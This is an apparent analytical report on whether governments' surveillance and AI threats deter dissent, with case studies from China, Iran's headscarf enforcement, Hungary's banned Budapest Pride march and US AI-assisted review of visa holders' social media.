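It is harder to see how the imaginary score helped the Chinese state at home. Beijing publicly restricted scoring, and people who barely know about their own city's scheme are unlikely to fear a national one. The Spectator's *Chinese Whispers* describes a joke mocking Western reporting that spread on the Chinese platform Weibo: "-278 points: Immediate execution".

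Foreign critics made more use of the story. Brussee quotes speakers in European parliamentary debates and online commentators who described the score as the beginning of slavery, often to warn about technology in their own countries. He writes in *China's digital paradox* that the European Commission appeared to have drawn on such depictions when it proposed banning AI-based social scoring by public authorities. The ban may be sensible anyway, since Meritown shows that a government can want such a system. But, as Brussee argues, the exaggeration drew attention away from the surveillance that dissidents and minorities in China actually face. It may also have given Chinese agencies an unearned reputation for competence, although any effect of that reputation on behaviour would be hard to measure.

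### The calibration dilemma

An agency that uses software to look for future troublemakers has to choose a threshold, the level of suspicion at which the software flags a person. If the threshold is low, the software will flag many harmless people, but raising it means missing some real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" and argue that better AI cannot remove it, partly because real opponents are so rare.

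In their example, ten people in a population of a million are real threats. A system that is 99 per cent accurate catches about ten and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 999,990, or about 10,000 people. A person it flags therefore has roughly a one in 1,000 chance of being a threat. Police must then either ignore most of those flagged or harass thousands of people who have done nothing.

Better software can change this arithmetic by lowering the error rate, although they write that "no amount of processing power" can do so. Only the rarity of threats is fixed. If the system still catches all ten, the results for a million people are as follows.

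| Share of harmless people flagged | Harmless people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% |

An error rate of 1 per cent across 1.4 billion people means 14 million mistaken flags. An error rate of 0.001 per cent means 14,000, or about 40 for each of China's roughly 340 prefectures, the administrative areas below the provinces. Police in each prefecture could check that many people. The agency would still have to choose a threshold, but a bad choice would do it far less harm.

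Whether any system can reach an error rate of 0.001 per cent depends on the task. Systems that match good photographs already have very low error rates. Predicting dissent is harder, because some people who will join a protest next month have not yet decided to, and records of their past cannot show what they will decide. An agency would also struggle to measure its system's accuracy. To confirm an error rate of 0.001 per cent, it would need to test the system on hundreds of thousands of people it knew to be harmless, in a country where critics have learned to look harmless. Errors also accumulate if the software scans everyone again each day.

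Anastasopoulos and Lian argue more convincingly that people adapt. Once people learn which signals attract attention, they stop sending them, and software trained on last year's behaviour gets worse. A 2022 New York Times investigation, reprinted by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, called the new predictive tools "largely unproven" and described a man who turned off his phones, paid in cash and bought several train tickets to false destinations. But someone who has to live like this will find it difficult to organise anything, which helps the state even if its software never flags him.

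The time needed to check each flag matters as much as the number of flags. If an officer can dismiss a mistaken flag in ten minutes, 10,000 of them take about 1,700 hours, or roughly a year's work for one person. If each needs two days of investigation, they take 20,000 working days. Anastasopoulos and Lian treat human checking as a bottleneck, but language models can now read a person's messages and records and discard the obvious mistakes before an officer sees them. Nathan Attrill, who co-wrote the ASPI study, says in a news report carried by KION that AI lets the party "monitor more people, more closely, with less effort". But a model that checks flags using the same misleading data that produced them may repeat the errors, so automated checking will help less than one would expect from the raw numbers.

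The dilemma also assumes that a government suffers when it punishes harmless people. In Xinjiang, where the authorities have detained Uyghurs and other Muslims on a vast scale, police have used a data platform to generate lists of people to detain. Groot cites leaked documents on the platform's use. A state willing to treat a whole population as suspect can tolerate an error rate that would cause outrage in Shanghai.

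Better AI can therefore help an autocrat a good deal, most of all in finding known people and in checking flagged cases with little effort. The claim that it cannot help is most convincing when applied to predicting who will turn against the government.

### Facial recognition purchases and unrest

Beraja and colleagues found evidence that the surveillance equipment a police force owns matters. If surveillance worked mainly through belief, the equipment would matter less than what people had heard about it. They linked 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 to local police contracts with facial recognition companies. Police bought more of the technology in the quarter after unrest, so the places with the most software also had the most unrest, and a simple comparison between places would have been misleading.

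The researchers avoided this problem by using the weather. On days when unrest breaks out elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain help predict whether it will also break out in a given prefecture. Police software does not affect the weather. If the software works, the same weather should lead to less unrest in prefectures whose police had already bought more of it.

An increase of one standard deviation in past purchases, roughly a typical difference between prefectures, cut the effect of such weather on unrest by about a quarter. Where police had bought both software and high-resolution cameras, a comparable increase cut the effect by at least half. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, which counts against the idea that places that were well run or quick to adopt technology were simply calmer. The estimate for software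 alone is only borderline statistically significant in some versions of the analysis.

Cameras without the software had no effect on unrest. This counts against the explanation that the sight of cameras is what deters people, because passers-by cannot see whether software is analysing the pictures. Police hiring also fell in the year after a purchase, and a larger share of new recruits went to desk jobs, as we would expect if officers were using the systems.

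The study does not fully separate the effects of the software from the effects of its reputation. A police force that buys facial recognition may also advertise it, as Xiangyang's did, and the researchers had no data on such announcements. They list deterrence among the ways the software might work, along with identifying new faces in a protest and tracking suspicious people. They also caution that China's political stability does not rest primarily on AI. On this evidence, a bluff alone is a poor substitute for a working system, though some of a working system's effect may come from people's fear of it.

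### Red health codes in Henan

During the pandemic, China gave people a coloured code on their phones that determined where they could go. Green let the holder enter shops and workplaces, while yellow or red meant isolation. Bernot and Trevaskes explain in *Smart Governance, Smarter Surveillance* that an algorithm set the colour by estimating a person's risk of infection, while the authorities were gathering hospital, transport and phone location data.

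In April 2022, four rural banks in Henan province stopped customers from withdrawing their savings. Depositors planned to protest in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, and in June many found that their Covid health codes had turned red. Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* gives the official count as 1,317 people, of whom 446 were already in the city. Phoebe Zhang's *China officials who abused health codes to stop bank protests punished* reports that the other 871 had scanned Zhengzhou's code from home and that the red result kept them from travelling.

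Officials apparently had a list of bank customers, which they used to change the codes, though the city never explained how they got it. No software had predicted that these people would protest, and the calibration dilemma hardly arises when a government already has the names. The threat was real, since a red code kept its holder out of trains and public buildings. Confining people this way took only the misuse of a fairly simple database.

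The misuse was also easy to see. People who had been nowhere near an infection compared their codes and found that they had a bank in common. After national press coverage, the codes turned green again, and the city punished five officials for acting "without authorization". Three weeks later more depositors reported red codes, according to Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022). The depositors kept coming, and in July a protest in Zhengzhou over the frozen accounts ended in violence.

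### The White Paper protests

By autumn 2022, anger at pandemic controls had spread far beyond Henan. In October someone hung banners from Beijing's Sitong Bridge that denounced Xi as a dictator. In November crowds gathered in several cities, even though the authorities had cameras, phone records and health codes. Protesters held blank sheets of paper, which expressed dissent without giving censors any words to ban.

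Chin and Lin's interview appeared on 2 December, though they seem to have given it before the November protests, which they do not mention. They said it no longer mattered whether people disagreed with Xi, because he had the tools to enforce his will. On 7 December the government announced its broadest relaxation of pandemic controls so far.

Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "threshold whiplash", a cycle in which a regime tightens control until the backlash forces it to loosen it. They argue that a surveillance system built to identify individuals struggled to contain a mass response. This reading fits the condition from the start of the report, because lockdown had raised b, the benefit of protesting, and made staying at home a hardship in itself, while each additional marcher lowered everyone else's chance of punishment.

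The reversal had other causes besides the protests. The economy was doing badly, local governments were exhausted, and the Omicron variant spread too fast for contact tracing to keep up. The government might have relented within months even without the protests.

The surveillance still worked after the November crowds had gone home, when police could approach protesters one at a time. While the government was lifting the controls in December, police detained or pressured some of the people who had taken part, and censors removed discussion of the protests.

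## Iran: smart cameras announced against women without headscarves

Iranian officials said that cameras would recognise women who went out with their hair uncovered. This was a larger claim of the same kind as in Xiangyang, where passers-by could credit a camera with work that clerks had done. Iranian law requires women to wear a headscarf, or hijab, in public, and for years patrols known as the morality police enforced it by stopping women in the street. Obedience to this law is unusually easy to observe, because anyone walking through Tehran can see who has taken off her headscarf, whereas avoidance of a Wikipedia article shows up only as a drop in its traffic figures.

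### The claims of 2022 and 2023

Mohammad-Saleh Hashemi-Golpayegani, head of the state body for promoting virtue and preventing vice, described the plan in an interview shortly before the protests of September 2022. Cameras in public places would compare images of women with the national identity database, which holds biometric data on most citizens, and offenders could be fined. *Surveillance and Secrecy*, a March 2023 analysis by Kazemi and Mohajerin for the monitoring group Filterwatch, collected this claim and several that followed it.

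That September, Mahsa Amini, a 22-year-old Kurdish woman, died in custody after the morality police arrested her over her headscarf. Protests spread across the country, and the crackdown killed more than 500 people, according to AP's *Iran hesitates to enforce headscarf rules amid war, economic pressures* (2026).

Officials then talked more about cameras, and also about penalties. In October the chairman of parliament's legal committee, Mousa Ghazanfarabadi, said cameras would "reduce police presence and contact between citizens and the police", and suggested barring offenders from banks and public transport. In March 2023 another member of parliament spoke of cutting off offenders' phone and internet services.

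On 8 April 2023, Iran's police chief, Ahmad-Reza Radan, said that from the following Saturday police would use advanced technology to identify women without headscarves in public places, cars and shopping centres. JURIST's *Iran announces public surveillance to enforce religious dress code* quotes him as saying that police would first warn the women identified by the equipment and then refer them to the courts. A day later, the head of Tehran's traffic police said that traffic cameras already recorded women removing their hijab. Iran International's *In Battle To Enforce Hijab, Iran's Police Announce Increased Surveillance* (2023) notes that he did not say which agencies used the recordings.

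After Amini died in custody, officials had good reason to emphasize cameras, which don't use physical force. Kazemi and Mohajerin think the claims were meant to reassure the public that violent enforcement was ending and to repair the reputation of the morality police. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Hashemi-Golpayegani made his claim before Amini died. Officials may have wanted the cameras anyway, and found after her death that talking about them also made enforcement look less violent.

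### What the police could do in 2023

Kazemi and Mohajerin found that the police still relied on much older methods. Since at least 2019, the police had been texting warnings to the owners of cars in which someone had seen a woman without a headscarf. A number plate identifies the registered owner, whoever is driving, so these texts required no facial recognition. Men with long hair reported receiving them too, which suggests the pictures were poor.

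Security forces also posted photographs and videos of unveiled women on pro-government channels and asked followers to help identify the women. They would have had little need for this help if they could reliably match any face with the national database.

This evidence is partly anecdotal, and it does not rule out some use of facial recognition. In 2021 the research group IPVM reported that Iran's security forces had a contract with the Chinese company Tiandy. But searching a whole national database produces many false matches, and street images and the software of 2022 would have added to them. CFR's *The AI Assault on Women* adds that the identification databases draw mainly on identity-card photographs, and that advocates feared this would make matches imprecise.

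The programme that began on 15 April 2023 looked more like the old system than like Radan's description. According to an animation on the state-run Tasnim site, police would text a warning if a camera caught a woman without a hijab in a vehicle, and might impound the vehicle if she ignored it. Yasmin Green, head of Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, told the American broadcaster VOA that she saw "almost a scaling up of the enforcement", with no new technology that she could identify. She expected facial recognition to follow, because Iran had already bought it.

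### From number plates to phones

Much of what the police built next relied on informers to spot unveiled women. A mobile app called Nazer lets police officers and vetted members of the public report an unveiled woman in a vehicle by entering the number plate, place and time. The system then looks up the car's registered owner and sends them a text. The state has since extended the app to taxis, ambulances and public transport, according to *Iran turns to tech to crush dissent*.

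Vetting the informers makes sense given what happened in 2023, when police invited the whole public to report number plates. Many people reported cars whose passengers were wearing the chador, the long black veil the state most approves of, and Iran International describes the result as chaos.

The Nazer app and the texts are well documented, because UN investigators obtained the app and copies of the messages. The UN Human Rights Council's *Consolidated findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2026) describes a text in which police told a woman in May 2025 that they had identified her without a hijab for the fifth time. She had 48 hours to arrange for police to impound her car for two weeks.

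The best evidence of facial recognition concerns one university. Authorities installed it at the entrance to Amirkabir University in Tehran to find women without headscarves, according to the UN findings summarised in The Journal's *Iran increasingly electronically surveils women looking for headscarf violations, UN report warns*. Facial recognition is much easier at a gate than on a street, because people pass close to the camera and the software may have to compare each face only with those of students and staff.

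The UN investigators also found that the state flew drones over public places to look for women without headscarves. ABC News' *Women in Iran are going without hijabs* mentions flights over the 2024 Tehran book fair and the island of Kish. Someone still has to identify the women in the footage.

The evidence for AI on ordinary streets is weaker. The investigators referred to its "reported use" there and said only that they believed cameras on major roads were involved. The evidence for a plan to add 15,000 cameras in Tehran by March 2026 is an official's announcement. CFR states that the morality police have frequently used facial recognition. But its main figure, more than a million women warned by text, concerns vehicles, and all of those warnings could have been sent using number plates alone.

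In spring 2025 women on foot began to report warnings as well. Police could not have traced them by number plate, so they must have had another way to link a pedestrian to her phone. In Isfahan they reportedly used IMSI-catchers, devices that imitate a phone mast so that nearby phones reveal their identifying numbers. The Stimson Center describes police combining this phone data with camera footage and contactless identity-card readers. By that account, the camera shows that a woman is not wearing a headscarf, and her phone or card identifies her. The UN mission's report cites Filterwatch for the Isfahan system, so it is not independent confirmation.

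Such a system could still pick out the wrong person, because an IMSI-catcher detects every phone in range. Some women received warnings when they had not left home. The messages gave no time, place or evidence, and some went to a husband or father.

By 2025, the Iranian state could do much of what its officials had claimed in 2022, though mostly by other means. A woman who had dismissed the original claim as a bluff would have been roughly right about the face-matching, but police could still have found her.

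### Defiance and punishment

Many women had stopped covering their hair before the police announcement. In March, NPR's *Women across Iran are refusing to wear headscarves* (2023) described them going about bareheaded among posters with orders to cover their hair. Many continued after the programme began. In one video sent to VOA, women in what the sender said was Isfahan chanted "Radan, get lost". VOA could not verify the place or date of such videos, and a state-run newspaper called them fake, but later reporting from inside Iran clearly shows that the defiance was widespread.

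The announcement clearly failed to restore obedience. It may still have had some effect, because videos of defiance do not show women who put their scarves back on. The threat was more credible for drivers than for pedestrians in 2023, so counts of women without headscarves in cars and on pavements, before and after April, would have helped to isolate its effect, but the reporting contains nothing that precise.

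The condition p × s > b may explain why the effect was limited. A text from the police should raise p because it is good evidence that they can find the recipient, as a letter was for Austrian households that had not paid the licence fee. But a woman who receives one also learns that the police have caught her and so far done nothing worse than write to her, which Bentham would have called a loose inspection. The texts that reached women at home also weakened the threat, because they showed that a woman could be warned even if she stayed covered or indoors. And b was high for many women, who were refusing a rule they thought unjust in the name of someone who had died because of it.

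The punishments were real, however. Losing a car for two weeks is serious for someone who drives to work, and seizing it brings back the contact with police that cameras were supposed to remove. Activists say that in July 2024 police opened fire on a woman who was fleeing a checkpoint to keep her car from being impounded.

The harshest sentences fell on women whose public performances made them easy to find. RFE/RL's *Where Did Iran's Hijab Police Go?* reports that a court sentenced the singer Parastoo Ahmadi to 74 lashes for recording and performing a song without a hijab. She could be identified from her own video without facial recognition. Intelligence officers also reportedly arrested a gymnastics coach who had performed bareheaded in Tehran.

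Businesses are also easy to find. Authorities closed more than 50 cafés, restaurants and shops between late June and early September 2025 for serving women without headscarves. This gives owners a reason to police their customers and staff. In June 2026, a social media user quoted by Iran International described a company where most employees were women without hijab, who feared that an inspection could close it because of them.

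The state also held back from punishments it could have imposed. A new hijab law would have let police use facial recognition and traffic cameras and block offenders' access to banking, jobs and transport. The Supreme National Security Council stopped it from taking effect in December 2024, citing the risk of unrest, according to Truthdig's *In Defiance of the Law, Iranian Women Shed the Hijab*. DW's *Iranian women unveiled* (2025) reports that after Israel's war with Iran in June 2025, the warning texts stopped and the morality police disappeared from the streets.

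Anastasopoulos and Lian's account of Tehran, in which people saw the limits of camera enforcement and the panopticon bluff lost its force, is partly right, at least for 2023. But by 2025 the cameras and phone trackers were improving while enforcement was easing, so a technical failure cannot explain the change. Iran's leaders were increasingly able to identify women without headscarves but feared what would happen if they punished them all. Iran International quotes Holly Dagres of the Washington Institute, who told AP that the authorities were "overwhelmed by the sheer numbers".

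### The uprising of January 2026

On 28 December 2025, protests over the economy broke out and soon spread to all 31 provinces, with demands that went far beyond prices. Millions of people took part, even though they had every reason to expect that cameras would film them. Police had used street cameras to find and arrest people during the 2022 protests, and files hacked from a news agency linked to the Revolutionary Guards showed that the state was collecting information on protests from such footage.

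A human rights organisation counted at least 28 protesters and bystanders killed between 31 December and 3 January, but the crowds kept growing. On the evening of 8 January the government cut off internet, mobile and landline connections, and over the next two days security forces fired on crowds with rifles, shotguns and heavy machine guns, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026). Police were very unlikely to be relying on warning texts then, because the mobile network was down.

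The number of dead is still disputed. An official foundation put it at 3,117, including members of the security forces. A human rights organisation estimated more than 7,000, and Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the toll may have exceeded 30,000. The communications shutdown and Iran's refusal to admit UN investigators make a precise count impossible, but even the official figure is about six times AP's toll for the 2022 crackdown.

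The uprising is fairly clear evidence that surveillance does not deter crowds once they are angry and large enough. People came out despite known cameras, earlier arrests based on footage, and three years of official talk about smart identification. Surveillance may have kept others at home, but nobody can count them. By one estimate, the authorities had arrested more than 50,000 people by mid-February, and cameras could have helped to find some of them, as in 2022.

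It is harder to say how much fear contributed to the end of the protests. People who stayed home after 10 January had seen or heard of troops shooting into crowds, and on that day the prosecutor general declared that all protesters had committed "enmity against God", which carries the death penalty. But the violence also suppressed the protests directly, by killing and injuring protesters and scattering the rest, while the shutdown made it hard to organise anything new. Fear of being shot was surely one reason the protests ended. Fear of being identified had been present from the first day, so there is no similar reason to credit it.

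### Bare heads after the killings

The killings ended the uprising but did not restore the dress code. By June 2026 the hijab patrols had largely vanished from Iran's major cities, and women in Tehran were wearing sleeveless tops in public. "I haven't seen any hijab patrols in a very long time," one of them told RFE/RL. Women seem to have judged the specific risk of going without a headscarf, and they could see that police had stopped punishing it on most streets. If general fear of the state had made them cover their hair, they should have been covering it more after January.

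That judgement may need revising. In August 2026 Tehran's prosecutor announced a new office for "moral security", to be staffed by 12 judges. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran tightens monitoring of hijab compliance, social media in Tehran court* relays reports that the morality police were back. In September the new head of the Basij, a state militia, told his commanders to handle the headscarf issue without damaging internal cohesion. In November the judiciary announced arrests on one Tehran street for "promoting the abandonment of the hijab", according to AIthropology Lab's *Iran's women are not an argument* (2026). That same week a reporter for AFP's *Iranian women defy restrictions to embrace clothing freedom* (2026) visited a shopkeeper in central Tehran who was selling crop tops and short skirts but still kept long coats.

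## Hungary: facial recognition threatened against a banned Pride march

Every day, Iranian women had to judge the risk of going bareheaded, and nobody could count those who were too frightened to try. The Hungarian government aimed its threat at a single march, so observers could compare its turnout with earlier years.

In February 2025 the prime minister, Viktor Orbán, told the organisers of Budapest Pride, the capital's annual LGBTQ rights march, not to bother preparing for that year's parade. Parliament passed the law he wanted on 18 March, within a day and without public consultation, and it took effect on 15 April.

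### The ban, the fine and the cameras

The law banned any gathering that breached a 2021 child protection act, which barred minors from seeing content that depicts or promotes homosexuality or gender transition. Anyone who attended such a gathering risked a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500), and police could use facial recognition to find them. Police had been allowed to use the software in criminal investigations since 2015 and for petty offences that carry a jail term since 2024. The new law extended its use to all petty offences, including jaywalking, as Simon, Iwańska and colleagues note in *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the Charter of Fundamental Rights*.

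*Submission for the Thematic Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2025), by the Hungarian rights groups Háttér Society, Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and Hungarian Helsinki Committee, describes the penalties in detail. The state could collect an unpaid fine as a tax after 30 days, even if the marcher had appealed. Marchers could not choose community service or jail instead, which closed off a traditional form of civil disobedience. Organisers faced up to a year in prison, as did anyone who covered their face at a demonstration, so a marcher who wore a mask to avoid a €500 fine risked prison.

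Matching a marcher's face to a name would not be enough to prove the new offence, though, because it would not show that the person had heard a police warning. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *A gyülekezési joggal kapcsolatos jogszabály-módosítási javaslatok* (2026), a set of proposals for repealing the law, quotes the offence as applying to people who took part even though police had expressly told them, on the spot, that the gathering was prohibited. Marchers could not rely too heavily on this requirement, because an older rule already made it an offence to attend a banned assembly.

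### From a photograph to five candidates

Simon and colleagues explain how police were meant to identify marchers. Police would take a still image from their footage and send it to a system that Simon and colleagues associate with the Hungarian Institute for Forensic Sciences. The institute's register is built from photographs on identity cards, passports and driving licences, along with some criminal and asylum records. The software would compare the marcher's face with the register and return codes for the five closest matches. An officer would then decide which of the five might be the suspect.

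In older procedures, trained experts made the comparison. Under the new law, police could connect to the system directly for any petty offence, so the officer choosing among the five candidates might not have that training. If the software always returns five candidates, searching with a picture of a foreign visitor who is not in the register would return five Hungarians who were not in the picture.

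Much of this description is inferred from the text of the law, and the authorities did little to confirm it. Between March and July 2025, the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union sent information requests to the police, the ministries involved and the forensic institute. According to the three groups' submission, the authorities refused to disclose the software's brand, accuracy, speed or capacity. Police said they kept no statistics on wrongful identifications. When the union asked how they would handle thousands of demonstrators identified at once, the authorities cited a provision that related cases "may be merged". It was also hard to establish who operated the software. The forensic institute, Nemzeti Szakértői és Kutató Központ (2025), said it accessed the software only as a client, and the three groups name the Ministry of Energy as the operator.

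Someone deciding whether to march therefore knew more about the state's surveillance powers than an Iranian woman did in 2022. The Hungarian state had a working facial recognition system, a register of its citizens' faces and a law that let police search the register. But nobody outside the government knew whether the system would work on a crowd.

### The argument that it breached EU law

The EU's AI Act bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, with a few exceptions. Simon and colleagues argue that the Hungarian law allowed this banned use. To support that claim, they have to show that the facial recognition searches would be in real time and for law enforcement, and that no exception applies.

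Two of these points are fairly easy to settle. The EU's top court treats an offence as criminal if its nature and penalty are punitive, whatever a country calls it, so Hungary could not avoid the EU's ban by labelling attendance a petty offence. The ban's exceptions cover purposes such as searching for particular victims, preventing imminent threats and prosecuting serious crimes, and identifying people at a Pride march is none of these.

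The argument about timing is weaker. The AI Act counts a search as real-time if there is only a short delay, and the European Commission's guidelines extend this to any delay so short that the person has probably not left the scene. If Hungarian police opened a case during a march and queried the system on the spot, the search would count as real-time. But they could also film the march and search the footage a week later. The ban on real-time identification would not cover that later search, so the case against it would have to rest on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Simon and colleagues have a strong precedent for that case in *Glukhin v. Russia*, in which the European Court of Human Rights found that using facial recognition to identify and arrest a peaceful protester violated his right to privacy.

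In April 2026 the EU's top court ruled against Hungary over its 2021 child protection act. The court found "a particularly serious interference with several fundamental rights" (quoted in Pollet, 2026, *EU top court strikes down Hungary’s anti-LGBTQ+ rules*). The judgment removed the legal basis for the Pride ban but did not decide whether police may use facial recognition to identify marchers.

### The march of 28 June 2025

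In mid-June Budapest's mayor, Orbán opponent Gergely Karácsony, announced that the city would host Pride as a municipal event. He argued that the law on assemblies did not apply to such events. The police disagreed and banned the march on 19 June. The justice minister threatened the organisers with prison and the marchers with fines. A few days before the march, technicians put up temporary cameras along the planned route. On the eve of the march, Orbán said that police would not break it up but that there could be legal consequences.

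The march was the largest Pride event Hungary had ever seen. *Budapest police say won't prosecute Pride participants* (Silk, 2025) reports that organisers put attendance at more than 200,000, against a previous record of 35,000. Some organisers' estimates went as high as 470,000. The lowest figure, from Associated Press' *Around 100,000 march in Budapest Pride event in defiance of Hungary’s ban* (2025), is still nearly three times the old record.

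Police diverted the crowd from its planned route to keep it away from far-right counter-protesters, so some of the new cameras may have missed it, though police also had camera vans in the city. Telex reports in *Despite ban, Budapest Pride bigger than ever* that technicians were taking down the temporary cameras within an hour of the end of the event. Police could still have searched the recordings later.

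### Whether police used the software

Telex, a Hungarian news site, asked the police whether they had used facial recognition on the marchers and whether they would impose fines. The police replied that they would "act in accordance with the applicable laws" and were investigating.

Other accounts conflict. The Associated Press wrote only that authorities "were expected to use" facial recognition. Silk writes that they used it to identify participants "in advance", but gives no source and does not explain how police could identify marchers before the march. ILGA-Europe's *Annual Review of the Human Rights Situation* relays a claim by Ákos Hadházy, an independent member of parliament, that police used the software to track participants. None of these accounts describes a marcher whom the software identified.

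On 7 July the police announced that they would not start proceedings against anyone who had attended. According to Telex's *Police will not initiate proceedings against Budapest Pride participants* (2025), they said this was because the organisers' statements and the city's role might have led many people to believe that the march was legal.

This decision is some evidence that police did not run the marchers' faces through the system. By law, police may request a search only after opening formal proceedings, and they said they would open none against participants. But they may not have followed this rule, and their investigation of the organisers might have given them grounds for a search. It is still unknown whether they used the software, though the marchers were not fined.

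### Why the threat failed to keep people away

The ban made many people angry enough to march for the first time. Dániel Döbrentey, a lawyer at the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, predicted this in the spring, when he said in SBS's *LGBTIQ+ events banned by Hungary's government* that thousands of people who had never attended Pride were outraged because they saw the law as an attack on freedom of assembly. At the march, a Telex reporter met an older woman whose sign read that it was her first Pride. She said at least five people had told her it was theirs too. Another marcher had come "for freedom and against exclusion in general". In the condition p × s > b, the threat was meant to raise p, the perceived chance of being caught, but it also raised b, because attending now meant defying Orbán.

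This explanation fits the timing and size of the increase better than any other. A few interviews cannot show how many people felt the same way, but tens of thousands marched who had stayed at home in years when marching was legal and safe. The city's protection and the low chance of a fine cannot explain this on their own, because at most they brought the risk back down towards what it had been in those years.

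The city's involvement probably still mattered, because it gave marchers a defence if police tried to fine them. The police later accepted a version of that defence. But the protection was disputed, and anyone following the news knew that the police had banned the march and that the justice minister considered it unlawful.

The size of the crowd also offered protection, since police would have had to pick a suspect from five candidates for each of 100,000 or more people. Rights groups said this openly before a later march. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Pécs Pride 2025* (2025) said that "the more people attend Pride, the less risky it becomes for everyone". People in Budapest had good reason to expect a large crowd. Thousands had protested against the law in April, the mayor was hosting the march, and more than 70 members of the European Parliament took part.

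It is harder to tell whether marchers doubted that the government would carry out its threat. Orbán's promise not to break up the march must have reassured some of them about violence, but it did not rule out fines. The day after the march, opposition politicians still feared mass penalties, according to Keystone-SDA's *Record Pride in Budapest could be followed by record penalties* (2025). The maximum fine of €500 was also modest compared with the punishments in Iran. Many people could accept that risk for a cause they cared about, so marchers may have believed the threat and come anyway.

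The threat of facial recognition may still have deterred some people, despite the record turnout. Being identified at Pride can reveal a person's sexual orientation, which may be much worse than a fine for someone who has not told their family or employer. Many such people could have stayed at home while an even larger number of first-time marchers took their place. The three rights groups also report that organisers of smaller LGBTQ events had to cancel them or look for a friendly local government to protect them. Those organisers were responding mainly to the ban and the threat of prosecution, which would have had much the same effect without cameras.

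### Pécs and the cases against organisers

Pécs, a city in southern Hungary, holds the country's only other annual Pride march. Police banned it in September 2025, and the supreme court upheld the ban. The organiser, Géza Buzás-Hábel, held the march anyway on 4 October, without the municipal status that the Budapest march had claimed, and about 10,000 people came, according to ILGA-Europe's *Hungary Assembly Act Timeline* (2026). Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; Hungary 2025* describes the turnout as another record and says police did not interfere.

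A city's protection was therefore not essential by October. But the Pécs marchers, unlike those in Budapest, had already seen the government threaten fines and then impose none. The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union (TASZ) pointed this out in its legal advice before the Pécs march, *Pride betiltás* (2025). British drivers seem to have learned in a similar way how rarely police gave breath tests, but that took several years, whereas the Hungarian police announced nine days after the Budapest march that they would not fine participants.

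The authorities were less lenient towards organisers. Prosecutors charged Karácsony in January 2026 and Buzás-Hábel in February, and asked the courts to fine both men without a trial. Prosecutors didn't need facial recognition in either case, since both men had organised their marches publicly under their own names. In March both courts suspended the proceedings and asked the Constitutional Court to examine the law. Police still enforced the ban that month, prohibiting a silent, stationary demonstration planned for International Transgender Day of Visibility.

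### After the change of government

Orbán lost the April 2026 election to Péter Magyar, whose party won two-thirds of the seats in parliament. Magyar had avoided the subject of LGBTQ rights during the campaign, and his government did not repeal the law before the next Budapest Pride. The police accepted the march planned for 27 June even though the ban, the fines and the facial recognition rule were still in force, as HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026) reports.

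*Hungary holds first post-Orban Budapest Pride march* (Sasipornkarn, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people marched in scorching heat. If fear had kept many people away in 2025, the crowd should have grown once the threat was gone. It seems to have shrunk, which again suggests that the ban had attracted more people than it deterred. The comparison is rough because the heat may have kept some people away, and Telex had also described the much larger 2025 crowd as "tens of thousands".

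On 13 October 2026 parliament voted 139 to 51 to remove the passages on homosexuality and transgender identity from the child protection act. Ellerton (2026) reports in *Hungarian Parliament Votes to Repeal the "Homo-Propaganda" Law* that the act now restricts content that could "seriously impair" a child's development. The assembly ban depended on the deleted passages, so police would find it much harder to use the ban against Pride. Facial recognition falls under a separate act, and neither Ellerton nor Meduza's *Hungary’s parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ ‘propaganda’ restrictions* (2026) mentions any change to that act. Police can apparently still use the software to look for anyone suspected of a petty offence, such as jaywalking.

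## United States: AI review of visa holders' social media

Foreign students in the United States can lose the right to live there for posting about the war in Gaza, and in March 2025 American officials let it be known that AI would help them find such posts. The penalty is more severe than in Budapest, where a marcher risked a fine of up to €500.

Axios' *State Dept. to use AI to revoke visas of foreign students* (2025) quotes unnamed senior State Department officials on an effort called "Catch and Revoke". Secretary of State Marco Rubio wanted to cancel the visas of foreigners who appeared to support Hamas or other groups the US lists as terrorist. The effort included "AI-assisted reviews" of the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders. Reviewers would look mainly for sympathy with terrorism expressed after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, and a post that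 looked "pro-Hamas" could be grounds for revoking a visa. The officials did not name the software or explain who would check its results.

Some of what they described needed no AI. They had gone through the records of 100,000 people in a database of foreign students, looking for visas revoked after an arrest or a suspension from university. They were also checking lawsuits by Jewish students and news reports about demonstrations. The Knight First Amendment Institute lists a State Department cable from the previous week titled "Catch and Revoke: National Security Through Timely Processing of Visa Systems Messages". The title suggests the effort began at least partly as a faster way to handle alerts about visa holders.

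### How analysts found the best-known targets

Axios published its report on 6 March 2025. Two days later, federal agents arrested Mahmoud Khalil, a permanent resident who had been a spokesman for pro-Palestinian protesters at Columbia University. They soon arrested other students and academics, and two scholarly associations sued, including the American Association of University Professors (AAUP). Their case, *AAUP v. Rubio*, went to trial in Massachusetts in July 2025, and officials had to explain under oath how they had chosen their targets.

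The Knight First Amendment Institute (2025), whose lawyers represented the associations, summarised the testimony day by day. Peter Hatch, a senior official at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), said the agency had assembled a "Tiger Team" of analysts to investigate student protesters. The team worked from about 5,000 names on Canary Mission, a pro-Israel website that publishes profiles of activists, and quickly wrote more than 100 reports. Another official, Andre Watson, passed cases to the State Department and said he had never declined to refer one.

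The reports drew on public material. The one on Rümeysa Öztürk, a doctoral student at Tufts University, included an opinion piece she had co-written for the student newspaper and her Canary Mission page. The report on Khalil included news articles about his part in the protests. Analysts dated that report 6 March, Watson referred the case on 7 March, and agents arrested Khalil on 8 March.

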